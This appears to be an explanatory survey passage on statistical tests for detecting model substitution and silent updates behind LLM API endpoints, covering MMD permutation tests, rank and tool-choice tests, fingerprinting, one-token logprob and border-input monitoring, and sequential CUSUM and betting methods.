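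Gao and her coauthors had the most success with a very simple kernel, based on the Hamming distance, which counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. Suppose two endpoints each complete "The sky is" three times, and treat each word as a token:

| Endpoint A | Endpoint B |
|---|---|
| blue and clear | grey and cloudy |
| blue and bright | grey and clear |
| blue and clear | grey and cloudy |

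The three pairs of answers within A match in 3, 2 and 2 positions, as do the three within B, so each endpoint averages 7/3. The nine pairs that take one answer from each endpoint match in 11 positions in total, an average of 11/9. The estimated MMD is 7/3 + 7/3 − 22/9, or about 2.2.

A permutation test checks whether an MMD of 2.2 is more than chance would produce. If both endpoints serve the same model, the labels A and B are arbitrary, and any other division of the six answers into two groups of three was just as likely. There are 20 such divisions. Only the real one and the one with A and B swapped give an MMD of 2.2, while the other 18 give values between −0.6 and 1.1. The p-value is therefore 2 in 20, or 0.10, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold even though the endpoints disagree about the color of the sky every time. Three answers from each endpoint can never give a lower p-value,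 but four from each could give 2 in 70, or 0.029. Realistic samples have too many divisions to try them all, so a program tries about a thousand chosen at random.

With several prompts, the test compares answers only with other answers to the same prompt, then averages the results. Instead of shuffling, a tester who can run the reference model freely can draw a thousand pairs of samples from it to see how large the MMD gets by chance.

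The MMD with a Hamming kernel depends only on how often each token appears at each position, so it can miss differences in how tokens are combined. If one endpoint answers "red car" or "blue van" equally often, and the other answers "red van" or "blue car" equally often, the MMD is zero although they never give the same answer. A kernel that counted only exact matches would detect such differences in theory, but in practice it would need far more samples because long answers almost never match exactly.

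### What the test can detect

To measure the test's power, Gao and colleagues altered open models in known ways. They asked each model to continue 25 snippets of Wikipedia articles in five languages, for up to 50 tokens, and took an average of ten answers per prompt from the original and the altered version. The alterations included quantization and a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the wording that lets a company recognize its own text later. The median power was 77.4 percent, but it varied enormously from model to model:

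| Model | 4-bit version detected | 8-bit version detected | Watermark detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 93% | 79% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 8% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 100% | 54% |
| Mistral 7B | 89% | 30% | 72% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 12% | 6% | 43% |

The false alarm rate was 4 to 7 percent, so the test could barely detect the 8-bit versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. It always detected the replacement of one model with another, except within the Llama family, where it failed to distinguish Llama 3.1 70B from the 8B version about a quarter of the time.

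The test could also detect fine-tuning on a subject unrelated to its prompts. After Llama 3 8B had trained for 42 steps on programming examples, the test detected the change from the model's Wikipedia continuations more than half the time. This is encouraging because people watching for silent updates can't know in advance what the provider trained the new version on.

In the summer of 2024, the team applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints from nine companies serving four Llama models. Running a model at 16 bits instead of the full 32 is accepted practice, so an endpoint failed only if it differed from both versions. The team set the false alarm rate at 1 percent, repeated each test on ten samples and failed an endpoint only if at least half of those tests did.

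Eleven endpoints failed, and a count of the paper's endpoint-by-endpoint results confirms that number. They were all four of Perplexity's, three of Amazon's four, two of Groq's four, one of Fireworks' four and one of Replicate's two. All 13 endpoints from Azure, Deepinfra, Together and Anyscale passed. (Liang is a co-founder of Together AI. The paper discloses this and adds that no provider saw the results before publication.)

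The total of eleven failing endpoints depends on the prompts, though. With the Wikipedia prompts alone, only eight would have failed. The other three differed from the reference only on programming or chat prompts. The team tried those prompts on the two smaller models but not on the two larger ones, so eleven may be an undercount.

### Comparing lengths, ranks and tool choices

Another approach is to reduce each answer to a single number, such as its word count. Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, compare these numbers with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (K-S) test, which looks for the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

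$$D = \max_x \lvert F_P(x) - F_Q(x) \rvert$$

Here $F_P(x)$ is the share of the first endpoint's answers for which the measured feature is at most $x$. If 60 percent of the first endpoint's answers have at most 100 words but 35 percent of the second's do, $D$ is at least 0.25. The team ran the test on about a dozen features, including sentiment and variety of vocabulary, with a Bonferroni correction for the number of tests.

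The K-S test requires only text, but in this study it required a large amount. Dima and colleagues mixed fictional reviews, news stories and tweets from two old OpenAI models in varying proportions. With 11,000 texts in each collection, the test used only word counts to distinguish two collections 97 percent of the time when their shares of the newer model's texts differed by 3 percentage points. When the shares differed by 2 points, it always failed with 11,000 texts but succeeded 84 percent of the time with 22,000.

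The change was probably unusually easy to detect by word count here, because the newer model's texts were more than two and a half times as long. A quantized model that writes answers of the usual length would pass a word-count test. The advantage of the K-S test over the MMD is that a positive result identifies a feature that changed.

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, send each prompt to the endpoint only once, but they need a local copy of the model, which they use to generate 100 more answers. They score each of the 101 answers by finding each token's position in the local model's list of likely next tokens and averaging the logarithms of those positions. The endpoint's answer gets a rank $r$, the share of local answers that score lower, with ties broken at random.

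If the endpoint serves the same model, its answer is just another draw from the same distribution, and $r$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Over 100 prompts, about ten ranks should land in each tenth of that range. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far the sorted ranks $r_{(1)}, \dots, r_{(n)}$ depart from an even spread:

$$W = \sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(r_{(k)} - \frac{k - 0.5}{n}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}$$

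The prompts can be ordinary user questions, and none of them repeats, so a dishonest provider would struggle to recognize the audit and route its prompts to the real model. The audit requires a local copy of the model, so it can't be used on closed models such as GPT-6 or Claude.

Some agent services return only the model's choice of tool, not the text of its answer. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses that choice to test whether two endpoints serve the same model. It gives the model a task, such as scheduling a meeting, and a randomly ordered list of tools that have different names but would do the task equally well. It repeats each of 20 such tasks 50 times and records how often the model picks each tool. The test is again an MMD with a permutation test, but the kernel is 1 if two responses chose the same tool for the same task and 0 otherwise. With this kernel, the MMD reduces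 to the squared distance between the two endpoints' tables of tool frequencies.

The tool-choice test told apart all 630 pairs of 36 open models and raised no false alarm when it compared each model with itself. The Hamming-based test did equally well on these pairs, so accuracy at telling models apart is no reason to prefer the tool-choice test. The tool-choice test also works on closed models when the developer's own endpoint can serve as the reference. Nine OpenAI models sold through the reseller OpenRouter all matched their official versions.

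### Two objections: mixed traffic and honest differences

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) showed that a dishonest provider could evade the Hamming-based test by sending only some requests to a cheaper substitute. When an 8-bit version of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model answered 20 percent of requests, the test's power fell to about 5 percent, the same as its false alarm rate.

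The formula for the MMD explains why mixing is so effective. If a share $\rho$ of the answers comes from a substitute with distribution $R$, then $Q = (1-\rho)P + \rho R$. The average feature list moves only a fraction $\rho$ of the way toward the substitute's, and the MMD squares that distance:

$$\text{MMD}(P,Q) = \lVert \rho\,(\mu_P - \mu_R) \rVert^2 = \rho^2\,\text{MMD}(P,R)$$

At 20 percent, only 4 percent of the original signal remains. Chance fluctuations in the estimate are inversely proportional to the number of answers, so a tester would need about 25 times as many answers for the same power, or more than 6,000 from each side instead of 250.

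The other two tests can also miss mixed traffic. Zhu and colleagues varied the substituted share from zero to 100 percent and averaged each test's power over that range. Against a 4-bit version of Gemma 2 9B, average power was 39 percent for the rank test and 21 percent for the Hamming-based test. Each used 100 requests to the endpoint, and the rank test also used 10,000 local answers. Neither averaged more than about 25 percent against any 8-bit version, whether the prompts were ordinary chats, programming tasks or math problems. The tool-choice test stopped detecting GPT-4o mini in place of GPT-4o when the cheaper model handled half the requests. Wang and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that the provider must still serve the real model for a substantial share of traffic. But saving money on half its requests without getting caught would give a provider good reason to substitute a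 cheaper model.

Cai and colleagues also objected that legitimate differences in inference software can cause a test to flag an endpoint. They ran Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B locally and sent the same 100 prompts to several commercial services, with random sampling turned off throughout, and the outputs never matched exactly. They also cited the large distances that Gao's team had measured for Together, but all four Together endpoints passed the test, which weakens the example.

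Zhu and colleagues tested a Mistral endpoint run by Hugging Face, and the Hamming-based test rejected it as a match every time. The service was dropping the space at the start of each answer, which moved every later character by one position. Once the team put the space back, the rejection rate fell to 21 percent.

Hidden system prompts can also trigger these tests when the weights are unchanged. Wang and colleagues added three system prompts to each of five small open models. The Hamming-based test rejected 10 of the 15 combinations, the rank test 8 and the tool-choice test 1. For three of the models, a system prompt of a single space was enough to trigger the Hamming-based test.

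These results were false alarms only if the tester wanted to know whether the provider had swapped the model, as Wang and colleagues did. A tester looking for silent updates would be right to count a new system prompt, because the prompt is part of the served system.

One reply to both objections is to widen the null hypothesis, so that an endpoint fails only if it fits none of the ways in which an honest provider might serve the model. Gao and colleagues did this in a small way when they accepted both 16-bit and 32-bit versions. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, accept 16 to 19 configurations, with different temperatures, penalties for repetition, system prompts and levels of compression. They use a local copy of the model to measure how surprising each answer is:

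$$z(T) = \frac{\sum_t \left(s_t(T) - H_t(T)\right)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2(T)}}$$

Here $s_t$ is the surprise of the token at position $t$ (minus the logarithm of its probability), and $H_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ are the mean and variance of that surprise when the model itself samples the token at temperature $T$. The method picks the temperature that brings the sum of the scores for the whole batch closest to zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3. An unusual but legitimate setting shifts the scores of all the answers a little, and the fitted temperature corrects for most of that shift. If a different model answers a few of the requests, those answers look very unusual at any temperature.

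When 10 percent of 200 requests went to a substitute, this method detected the substitution at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 experiments. The Hamming-based and rank tests, recalibrated to tolerate the same configurations, had no power to detect it. The false alarm rate stayed below 7 percent on all 26 commercial endpoints that the team assumed were honest, based only on the providers' statements and a short check of the temperature setting.

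The tolerance can let silent updates go undetected. Three endpoints that served a 4-bit version of Qwen3.8-27B almost never triggered the test because its list of acceptable configurations included compressed weights. The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release, Qwen3.6-27B. When 10 percent of requests went to it, the test's power ranged from zero to 69 percent, depending on the host and the length of the answers. A rollback to an older version, or an update that changes the model only slightly, could be just as hard to detect. The method also requires the model's weights, so for closed models it can't replace comparisons with saved samples.

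### How fingerprinting differs

Fingerprinting tools try to identify which known model is answering by finding the closest match in a database of models. According to *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026), one such tool, LLMmap, can distinguish 42 model versions with more than 95 percent accuracy using eight questions.

A good fingerprint should survive small changes, so that it can identify a model even after someone has fine-tuned it or given it a new system prompt. Zhu and colleagues point out that an auditor wants the opposite, a test that detects small changes. Cai and colleagues measured the difference using a type of classifier that had identified the source of a text about 98 percent of the time when the candidates were different models. When they trained such classifiers to distinguish models from their own 8-bit versions, accuracy was about 50 percent,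 no better than chance.

Fingerprinting suits a different kind of fraud. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini. They used LLMmap to check 24 endpoints from three of these services, and 11 failed. They report substitution only when the fingerprint matches a specific other model, and they treat the match as supporting evidence rather than proof.

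Some methods try to both detect a substitution and identify the model being served. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses one set of very short answers to determine which family a model belongs to and check whether it is the model claimed. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has a model choose from five sets of options, such as letters, numbers or colors, 50 times per set, and first tests whether its choices differ from the official endpoint's. If they do, the method finds the substitute $s$ and the share of traffic $\pi$ sent to it that make the observed choices most likely. The expected frequencies are $(1-\pi)\,\theta_0 + \pi\,\theta_s$, where $\theta_0$ and $\theta_s$ are the stored frequencies for the advertised and substitute models. In simulations, the method usually identified the right substitute, and its estimates of the share improved with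 more requests. It assumes that the substitute is among the stored candidates and that the provider diverts a constant share of requests.

Neither assumption helps much with silent updates. An unannounced version will not be in anyone's database, and a fingerprint that survives fine-tuning will identify the updated model as the old one. Comparing an endpoint's current outputs with its earlier ones is a better way to detect these updates.

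### What a rejection leaves open

A test can reject $P = Q$ for both small and large changes, so a rejection doesn't show whether users would care. Gao and colleagues detected the 8-bit version of Llama 3 70B every time, yet Cai and colleagues found that the same model in another 8-bit format scored 77.8 percent on the standard benchmark MMLU, compared with 78.2 percent for the original. Zhang and colleagues found a much larger difference in Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose accuracy on medical exam questions fell from 84 percent at the official endpoint to about 37 percent at the shadow APIs.

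The size of the MMD is only a rough guide to how much a change matters. When Gao and colleagues compared endpoints on programming problems, the MMD explained about 39 percent of the variation in the accuracy gap between endpoints. Some of the mismatch arose because two endpoints can both fail nearly every problem while producing completely different outputs, such as wrong code from one and gibberish from the other. To learn whether a change matters, the tester still has to measure the behavior in question with the paired comparisons described earlier.

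A test that rejects the hypothesis that two endpoints serve the same model does not identify the cause of the difference. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the reference weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. A different model could explain that distance, but Perplexity's answers also varied less than the reference model's, which a lower temperature could cause with the same weights. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that their consistency test alone cannot distinguish a substituted model from added search results, tools or other changes to the serving software.

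Token counts can help narrow down why an endpoint fails a test. Many providers report how many input tokens they processed, and a number higher than the tester's own count suggests a hidden system prompt. Wang and colleagues found extra tokens at five of the nine OpenRouter endpoints where they compared the three tests. All three tests rejected one of the five, which was offered as Llama 3.2 3B and had about 25 extra tokens. The hidden text alone may explain the rejections, but a different model behind the same name could also have caused them.

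## Can a single output token reveal that a model has changed?

Two-sample tests on whole answers cost too much to run every hour. Chauvin and colleagues mention DailyBench, a project that ran standard tests on five hosted models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Chauvin's team developed two much cheaper tests that use only one token of output. Logprob tracking works on endpoints that return logprobs, and B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking) works on many that don't. Both tests detect only whether the served system has changed at all.

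A single output token can reveal that a model has changed because fine-tuning, quantization and most other changes alter nearly all of the model's weights. They therefore slightly shift the token probabilities on almost every prompt, including prompts unrelated to the update's purpose.

### Logprob tracking

The tester sends the single letter "x", asks for one token, and saves the logprobs of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. The numbers fluctuate a little between identical requests, so the tester repeats the request $N$ times in each of two periods and compares the averages:

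$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| \bar{a}_i^{(1)} - \bar{a}_i^{(2)} \right|$$

Here $\bar{a}_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar{a}_i^{(2)}$ are the average logprobs of token $i$ in the two periods, and $n$ is the number of distinct tokens that appeared in any response. If a token is missing from a response, the tester fills in the lowest logprob in that response, since the true value can't be higher.

Suppose an endpoint returns the two most likely tokens, and a tester sends three requests on Monday and three on Tuesday:

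| Token | Monday | Tuesday | Difference between averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It" | −0.50, −0.52, −0.51 | −0.56, −0.58, −0.57 | 0.06 |
| "Hello" | −1.20, −1.18, −1.22 | −1.10, −1.08, −1.12 | 0.10 |

$S$ is the average of 0.06 and 0.10, which is 0.08. As in the earlier example with three answers per endpoint, a permutation test gives a p-value of 0.10, the lowest possible with so few responses. With ten responses per day, the p-value could be as low as 1 in 92,000.

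In this example, the probability of "It" fell from about 60 to 57 percent. A tester who saw only the chosen tokens would need about 3,100 requests per day to detect that drop 80 percent of the time at a 5 percent false alarm rate. Logprobs give the probability directly, so a handful of requests is enough.

The choice of prompt has little effect on detection. Chauvin and colleagues tried 16 prompts of up to 33 tokens, and the longest improved the detection score by only about one percentage point over the prompt "x".

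### Prompts with two tied answers

Without logprobs, the tester sees only which token the model returned. At temperature zero, most prompts produce the same first token every time, and a small update doesn't change it. But on some prompts, which Chauvin and colleagues call border inputs, two tokens are tied for first place and the model may return either one. Even a tiny update can break the tie, after which the model almost always returns the same token.

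A low temperature makes this effect much stronger. Suppose two tokens are tied and an update raises the score of one by 0.01. At temperature 1, its share of the answers rises from 50 to 50.25 percent, a change too small to notice. At temperature 0.01 it rises to 73 percent, and at 0.001 to 99.995 percent. If that token had already been ahead by one point, the model would have chosen it almost every time at these low temperatures, both before and after the update.

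The team's theory expresses this as a signal-to-noise ratio for small changes:

$$\text{SNR}^2(h) = \frac{1}{T^2}\; h^\top J^\top \,\Sigma(p)\, J\, h, \qquad \Sigma(p) = \text{diag}(p) - pp^\top$$

The vector $h$ is the direction in which the update moves the weights, and $J$ describes how strongly each token's score responds to each weight, so $Jh$ lists the resulting shifts in the scores. The matrix $\Sigma(p)$ depends on the token probabilities $p$ and is zero when one token has all the probability. With only two possible tokens, the formula becomes

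$$\text{SNR}^2 = \frac{d^2\,p(1-p)}{T^2}$$

where $p$ is the probability of one token and $d$ is how far the update shifts the gap between the two scores. If the tokens are tied, $p(1-p)$ is 1/4 at every temperature, and dividing by $T^2$ makes the ratio grow without limit as the temperature falls. If one token leads by $\Delta$, then $p(1-p)$ shrinks roughly like $e^{-\Delta/T}$. That is much faster than $1/T^2$ grows, so the ratio falls to zero. The table gives $\text{SNR}^2$ as a multiple of $d^2$:

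| Temperature | Tied tokens | One token ahead by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.42 |
| 0.1 | 25 | 0.0045 |
| 0.05 | 100 | 0.0000008 |

The best possible test needs a number of requests inversely proportional to this figure, so at a tie, halving the temperature cuts the requests needed to a quarter. At temperature 1, a border input is hardly better than an ordinary prompt.

Computers round scores, which makes exact ties much more likely than they would be if scores could take any value. For example, one common 16-bit format can represent numbers between 16 and 32 only in steps of 0.125, so two slightly different scores can easily become equal. Rounding noise that varies with server traffic can also change which of two nearly tied scores is higher.

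The theory describes temperatures close to zero, but B3IT normally uses exactly zero, and providers seem to treat that setting differently. Chauvin reports in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* that the number of requests needed to find a border input approaches a limit as the temperature falls, then jumps to a different value at zero. The team suspects that special rules apply at temperature zero but can't fully explain the jump. The 50–50 split is therefore an idealization. If traffic helps determine which token is returned, a change in traffic could also shift the split without any update to the model.

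### Finding border inputs

B3IT finds border inputs by trial and error. It tries many short prompts, usually one token long, and sends each three times at the lowest temperature the endpoint allows. It keeps any prompt whose first output token varies and collects 50 reference answers to each.

Trying each prompt three times takes the fewest requests on average to find a border input, unless more than three quarters of prompts are border inputs. Two tries take only slightly more. If 1 prompt in 100 is a border input with an even split, finding one takes about 400 requests on average with either two or three tries, and about 456 with four.

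Chauvin and colleagues searched 131 inexpensive endpoints with 2,000 prompts each. They found at least one border input on 102 of them (78 percent) and at least five on 91 (69 percent). The number of border inputs found seems to depend on the host as well as the model. In an earlier search, the team found dozens for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Anthropic's endpoint but none in almost 15,000 requests to Amazon's.

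Border inputs rarely carry over from one model to another. If a prompt is a border input on one endpoint, its odds of being one on another endpoint are 2.4 times as high when both serve the same model, but only 1.07 times as high when they serve different models. Each endpoint therefore needs its own search for border inputs. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) points out that a monitor may need to repeat this search after every change. The paper's own monitor avoids the search by using the same prompts for every endpoint, but each check takes 800 short requests, compared with 15 for B3IT's standard check.

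### Checking whether the ties have broken

To check for a change, B3IT sends the border inputs again and compares the new answers with the reference answers. The simplest rule is to raise the alarm if a token appears in one set but not in the other. If $k$ tokens are tied and nothing has changed, the false alarm rate for one prompt is at most

$$k\,(q^{n_1} + q^{n_2}), \qquad q = \frac{k-1}{k}$$

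where $n_1$ is the number of reference answers, $n_2$ is the number of new ones, and $q$ is the chance that a single answer is not a particular one of the tied tokens. With two tied tokens, $q$ is 1/2. With 50 reference answers and three new ones, $q^{n_1}$ is practically zero, so the limit is $2 \times (1/2)^3$, or 25 percent. This is the chance that three tosses of a fair coin all land the same way.

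A false alarm rate of 25 percent is useless for hourly monitoring. Using five prompts and raising the alarm if any one of them fails would be even worse, with a rate of 76 percent. In the experiments, the team instead measured how far the answers to each prompt had moved and averaged the result over five prompts. The measure is the total variation distance:

$$\text{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \left|\hat{p}_i - \hat{q}_i\right|$$

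Here $\hat{p}_i$ and $\hat{q}_i$ are the shares of the reference and new answers that begin with token $i$. If the reference answers are evenly split, three identical new answers give a distance of 1/2, while a two-to-one split gives 1/6. A threshold on the average distance therefore amounts to requiring a certain number of prompts to give three identical answers. The following rates assume even splits and independent prompts:

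| Prompts that must give three identical answers | False alarm rate | Power if three of the five ties break | Power if all five break |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| At least 4 | 1.6% | 44% | 100% |
| All 5 | 0.1% | 6% | 100% |

Even the strictest rule would raise about nine false alarms a year if the tester ran it every hour.

Sending one prompt 15 times would cost the same and give a false alarm rate of only 0.006 percent, but the test would detect the update only if it broke that particular tie. Spreading the requests over several prompts makes it more likely that some ties break. In the team's experiments, five prompts with ten answers each outperformed one prompt with 50 answers.

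### The TinyChange benchmark

Researchers had mostly tested change-detection methods on a few obvious alterations, such as replacing one model with another. To find out how small a change these methods can detect, Chauvin and colleagues built TinyChange, which makes 58 altered versions of an open model. It fine-tunes some on 1 to 512 real conversations, adds random noise to the weights of others, and sets a fraction of the weights to zero in the rest (pruning). The alterations increase in size by powers of two. The conversations are ordinary exchanges with GPT-4, so the fine-tuned versions should be hard to tell from the original.

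The team compared each altered version with the original 1,000 times and ran 1,000 null tests comparing the original with itself. To imitate a busy server, they processed the logprob prompts in batches with unrelated user requests. They scored each method by its ROC AUC, the probability that a comparison with an altered model gives a larger test statistic than a null test. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

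The table also includes results from the B3IT paper. Costs are for a year of hourly sampling at $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens.

| Method | Models tested | Score | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | Five, up to 8 billion weights | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | The same five | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | The same five | 0.670 | $146 |
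| B3IT | Nine, up to 9 billion weights | About 0.9 | $2.2 |
| Model Equality Testing at temperature 0 | The same nine | 0.61 | About $2.2 |
| Model Equality Testing at temperature 0, more samples | The same nine | 0.88 | $67 |

Model Equality Testing is the Hamming-based test of whole answers that Gao's team developed. The first three rows aren't directly comparable with the last three because the papers used different models and the later paper added smaller alterations. The B3IT paper also ran logprob tracking on its nine models, and B3IT nearly matched it.

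Logprob tracking clearly beat Model Equality Testing, but its lead over the algebra questions is less certain because the 95 percent confidence intervals overlap (0.864 to 0.958 for logprob tracking and 0.802 to 0.944 for the questions). Logprob tracking has much clearer advantages in cost and in detecting small changes. When the team pruned weights, it scored at least 0.9 with 1 in 1,024 removed. To reach that score, the algebra questions needed 1 in 16 weights removed, and Model Equality Testing needed half.

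The $0.14 a year covers only one request an hour. The TinyChange comparisons used ten responses from each version, so a monitor on that budget would need ten hours after an update to collect enough new ones. Collecting ten responses every hour would cost about $1.40 a year. B3IT's $2.2 a year covers all 15 of its hourly requests, so the two methods differ little in cost.

The scores also give little information about how often each method would raise false alarms in practice. A monitor that runs every hour needs a false alarm rate far below 1 percent, and a method with an AUC of 0.9 may detect few changes at that rate. TinyChange also doesn't include quantization or system prompt changes, both plausible silent updates. Added noise resembles quantization in some ways but isn't a substitute for testing it.

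### Why LoRA updates are harder to detect

All the methods had difficulty detecting changes made with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a form of fine-tuning that takes fewer computing resources. LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and trains a much smaller set of added numbers. These form pairs of thin matrices, and the product of each pair is added to one of the model's large weight matrices.

LoRA moved the weights much less than full fine-tuning did. For the smallest model, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Chauvin and colleagues measured the distance between the original and updated weights:

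| Training steps | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000000043 | 0.000013 |
| 16 | 0.000000095 | 0.00013 |
| 256 | 0.000014 | 0.0035 |

By this measure, 256 steps of LoRA changed the model about as much as a single step of full fine-tuning. The team's explanation is that a LoRA update can move the weights in only a few independent directions, eight per matrix in TinyChange. If a full update has strengths $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ along its independent directions, the best approximation that uses only $k$ of them has size

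$$\lVert A_k \rVert = \sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_k^2}$$

which is smaller than the full update. But this can't account for the whole difference. Even if a full update were spread evenly over 1,000 directions, the best eight-direction version would be only about 11 times smaller, whereas the measured gap after one step was about 3,000-fold. TinyChange applied LoRA only to the attention layers, which probably explains some of the rest. It also used the same very low learning rate for both methods. Developers usually train LoRA at a higher rate, so real LoRA updates may be easier to detect than these results suggest.

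### Where one-token tests fail

Many endpoints don't return logprobs. In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues requested them from 710 working endpoints on OpenRouter, and 164 (23 percent) returned them. Access to logprobs from the best-known closed models has since become less reliable. According to *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), GPT-4.1 returned up to 20 per token, GPT-5 returned none, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned at most five and only in some configurations. Google withdrew them from Gemini with version 3.0 Pro, and Anthropic has never offered them for Claude.

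Support for logprobs can also change without warning. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user wrote that requests for GPT-5.2's logprobs had worked until a few days earlier. Another found that the server now failed on any request for two or more of the most likely tokens. A monitor that depended on those numbers would have had a gap in its record, possibly while something else was changing.

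B3IT works without logprobs, but it needs a low temperature and a visible first token. GPT-6 Astra offers neither logprobs nor a temperature setting, which rules out both logprob tracking and the standard form of B3IT. Reasoning models are also hard to test because their first token belongs to the reasoning. Two Amazon endpoints for OpenAI's gpt-oss models left the reasoning out of the response, so Chauvin and colleagues could not run the test on them. Some other endpoints returned nothing until the team allowed hundreds of reasoning tokens per request, which removes much of B3IT's cost advantage.

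A minimum output length also raises the cost. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI began requiring GPT-4.1 requests through OpenRouter, though not through its own API, to set a limit of at least 16 output tokens. If the model used all 16, hourly logprob tracking would cost about $1.70 a year instead of $0.14. That is still cheap, but a provider could set a much higher minimum.

When neither method works, testers can fall back on the multiple-choice prompts of Miao and colleagues, which need only text. Their test uses 250 requests and costs $0.003 to $0.048, depending on the model. Running it hourly would cost $26 to $420 a year, so daily testing is more realistic.

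Some changes affect only later tokens. A provider that wanted shorter answers could make the model more likely to stop after a few sentences without changing how it starts. In the B3IT experiments, the open model OLMo 2 produced the same first token for every prompt, so the team had to use the second. A one-letter prompt may also bypass the part of the system that changed. It is unlikely to trigger a safety filter for biology questions, for example, and a router might send it to a different model than it uses for difficult questions. A dishonest provider could recognize the prompt and answer it with the old model.

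The tests can also flag changes that no user would notice. B3IT scored 0.87 at detecting a single step of fine-tuning, and a large retraining can produce the same broken ties. New hardware can trigger a detection too. The monitor built by Leshin and colleagues flagged an endpoint run by the company Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed.

Chauvin argues that small changes are fine as long as providers disclose them, so that users can check whether their applications still work. If a provider hasn't disclosed a change, an alarm from a one-token test is a good reason to run the slower tests of refusals, sycophancy or accuracy. Those tests also need to run on a regular schedule, because a one-token test can miss a change that matters.

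## How can the moment of a change be found in a continuing stream?

The tests described so far compare two sets of answers from dates that someone has to choose. A person watching a continuing stream doesn't know when an update will come, or whether one will, so they have to decide after each new answer whether to raise an alarm. After an alarm, they also want to know the change point, the moment when the process producing the data changed.

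### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

Repeating a test every day raises the chance of a false alarm, just as testing many behaviors at once does. If a model never changes and an observer tests each day's new answers with a 5 percent false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79 percent.

False alarms also accumulate when each test pools all the answers collected so far. They accumulate more slowly than with separate batches because successive tests share most of their data, but the chance of at least one is still about 19 percent after ten equally spaced tests and 32 percent after 50, and it approaches certainty if the testing never stops.

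*Who Drifted* reran a test at the 5 percent significance level on a moving window after every new score from a judge model that had not changed. The test raised a false alarm in 75 percent of the streams from one dataset and 67 percent of those from another. On streams where the judge did change partway through, some of the apparent detections came before the change.

### CUSUM charts

The CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart, which dates from 1954, was designed for continuous monitoring. It keeps a running score:

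$$S_n = \max\left(0,\; S_{n-1} + \log\frac{p_1(x_n)}{p_0(x_n)}\right)$$

Here $p_0(x_n)$ is the probability of the latest result if nothing has changed, and $p_1(x_n)$ is its probability after the change the observer wants to detect. The observer raises the alarm when the score passes a threshold.

Suppose a model has always refused 5 percent of a certain kind of request, and the observer wants to catch a rise to 10 percent. Each refusal adds log(0.10/0.05), or 0.69, to a running score, and each answer subtracts 0.054. While the true rate is 5 percent, the score falls by an average of 0.017 per prompt and stays near zero, where it has a floor. At 10 percent, it rises by an average of 0.021 per prompt. Without the floor, a long period with few refusals would build up a deficit that later refusals would have to offset.

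A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but a longer delay. These approximate figures assume 100 prompts a day:

| Average time between false alarms | Threshold | Average delay after the change |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 3.7 | 140 prompts |
| One year | 6.2 | 260 prompts |
| Ten years | 8.5 | 370 prompts |

Making false alarms ten times rarer takes only about 110 more prompts, or roughly one more day. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) note in *E-detectors* that if both distributions are known, no method with the same frequency of false alarms has a shorter worst-case average delay.

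The chart also gives a best guess of when the change happened, which is the last time the score was at zero before the alarm. In this example, that guess would often be off by several dozen prompts, so it would give only an approximate day for the update.

CUSUM's weakness is that the observer must specify the change in advance. With these settings, the score rises on average only if the refusal rate exceeds 7.2 percent. A lasting rise from 5 to 7 percent would trigger the alarm only through a chance run of refusals.

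### Testing by betting

Testing by betting treats evidence as money. An observer starts with a wealth of 1 and, before each result, bets that the model has changed. The bets must be fair if nothing has changed, so in that case the wealth is not expected to grow. If it grows a lot, the model has probably changed.

In the refusal example, each refusal multiplies the wealth by 0.10/0.05 = 2, and each answer multiplies it by 0.90/0.95, or about 0.947. At the old refusal rate, the expected multiplier is

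$$0.05 \times 2 + 0.95 \times 0.947 = 1$$

so the bet is fair. A result called Ville's inequality then limits how often the wealth can grow large by luck:

$$\Pr\left(W_n \ge 1/\alpha \text{ at any time}\right) \le \alpha$$

With $\alpha$ at 5 percent, the observer raises the alarm when the wealth reaches 20. The 5 percent limit on the chance of a false alarm covers the whole stream, so the observer can check after every prompt and stop at any time without exceeding it. Statisticians call such a test anytime-valid and a wealth with this property an e-process.

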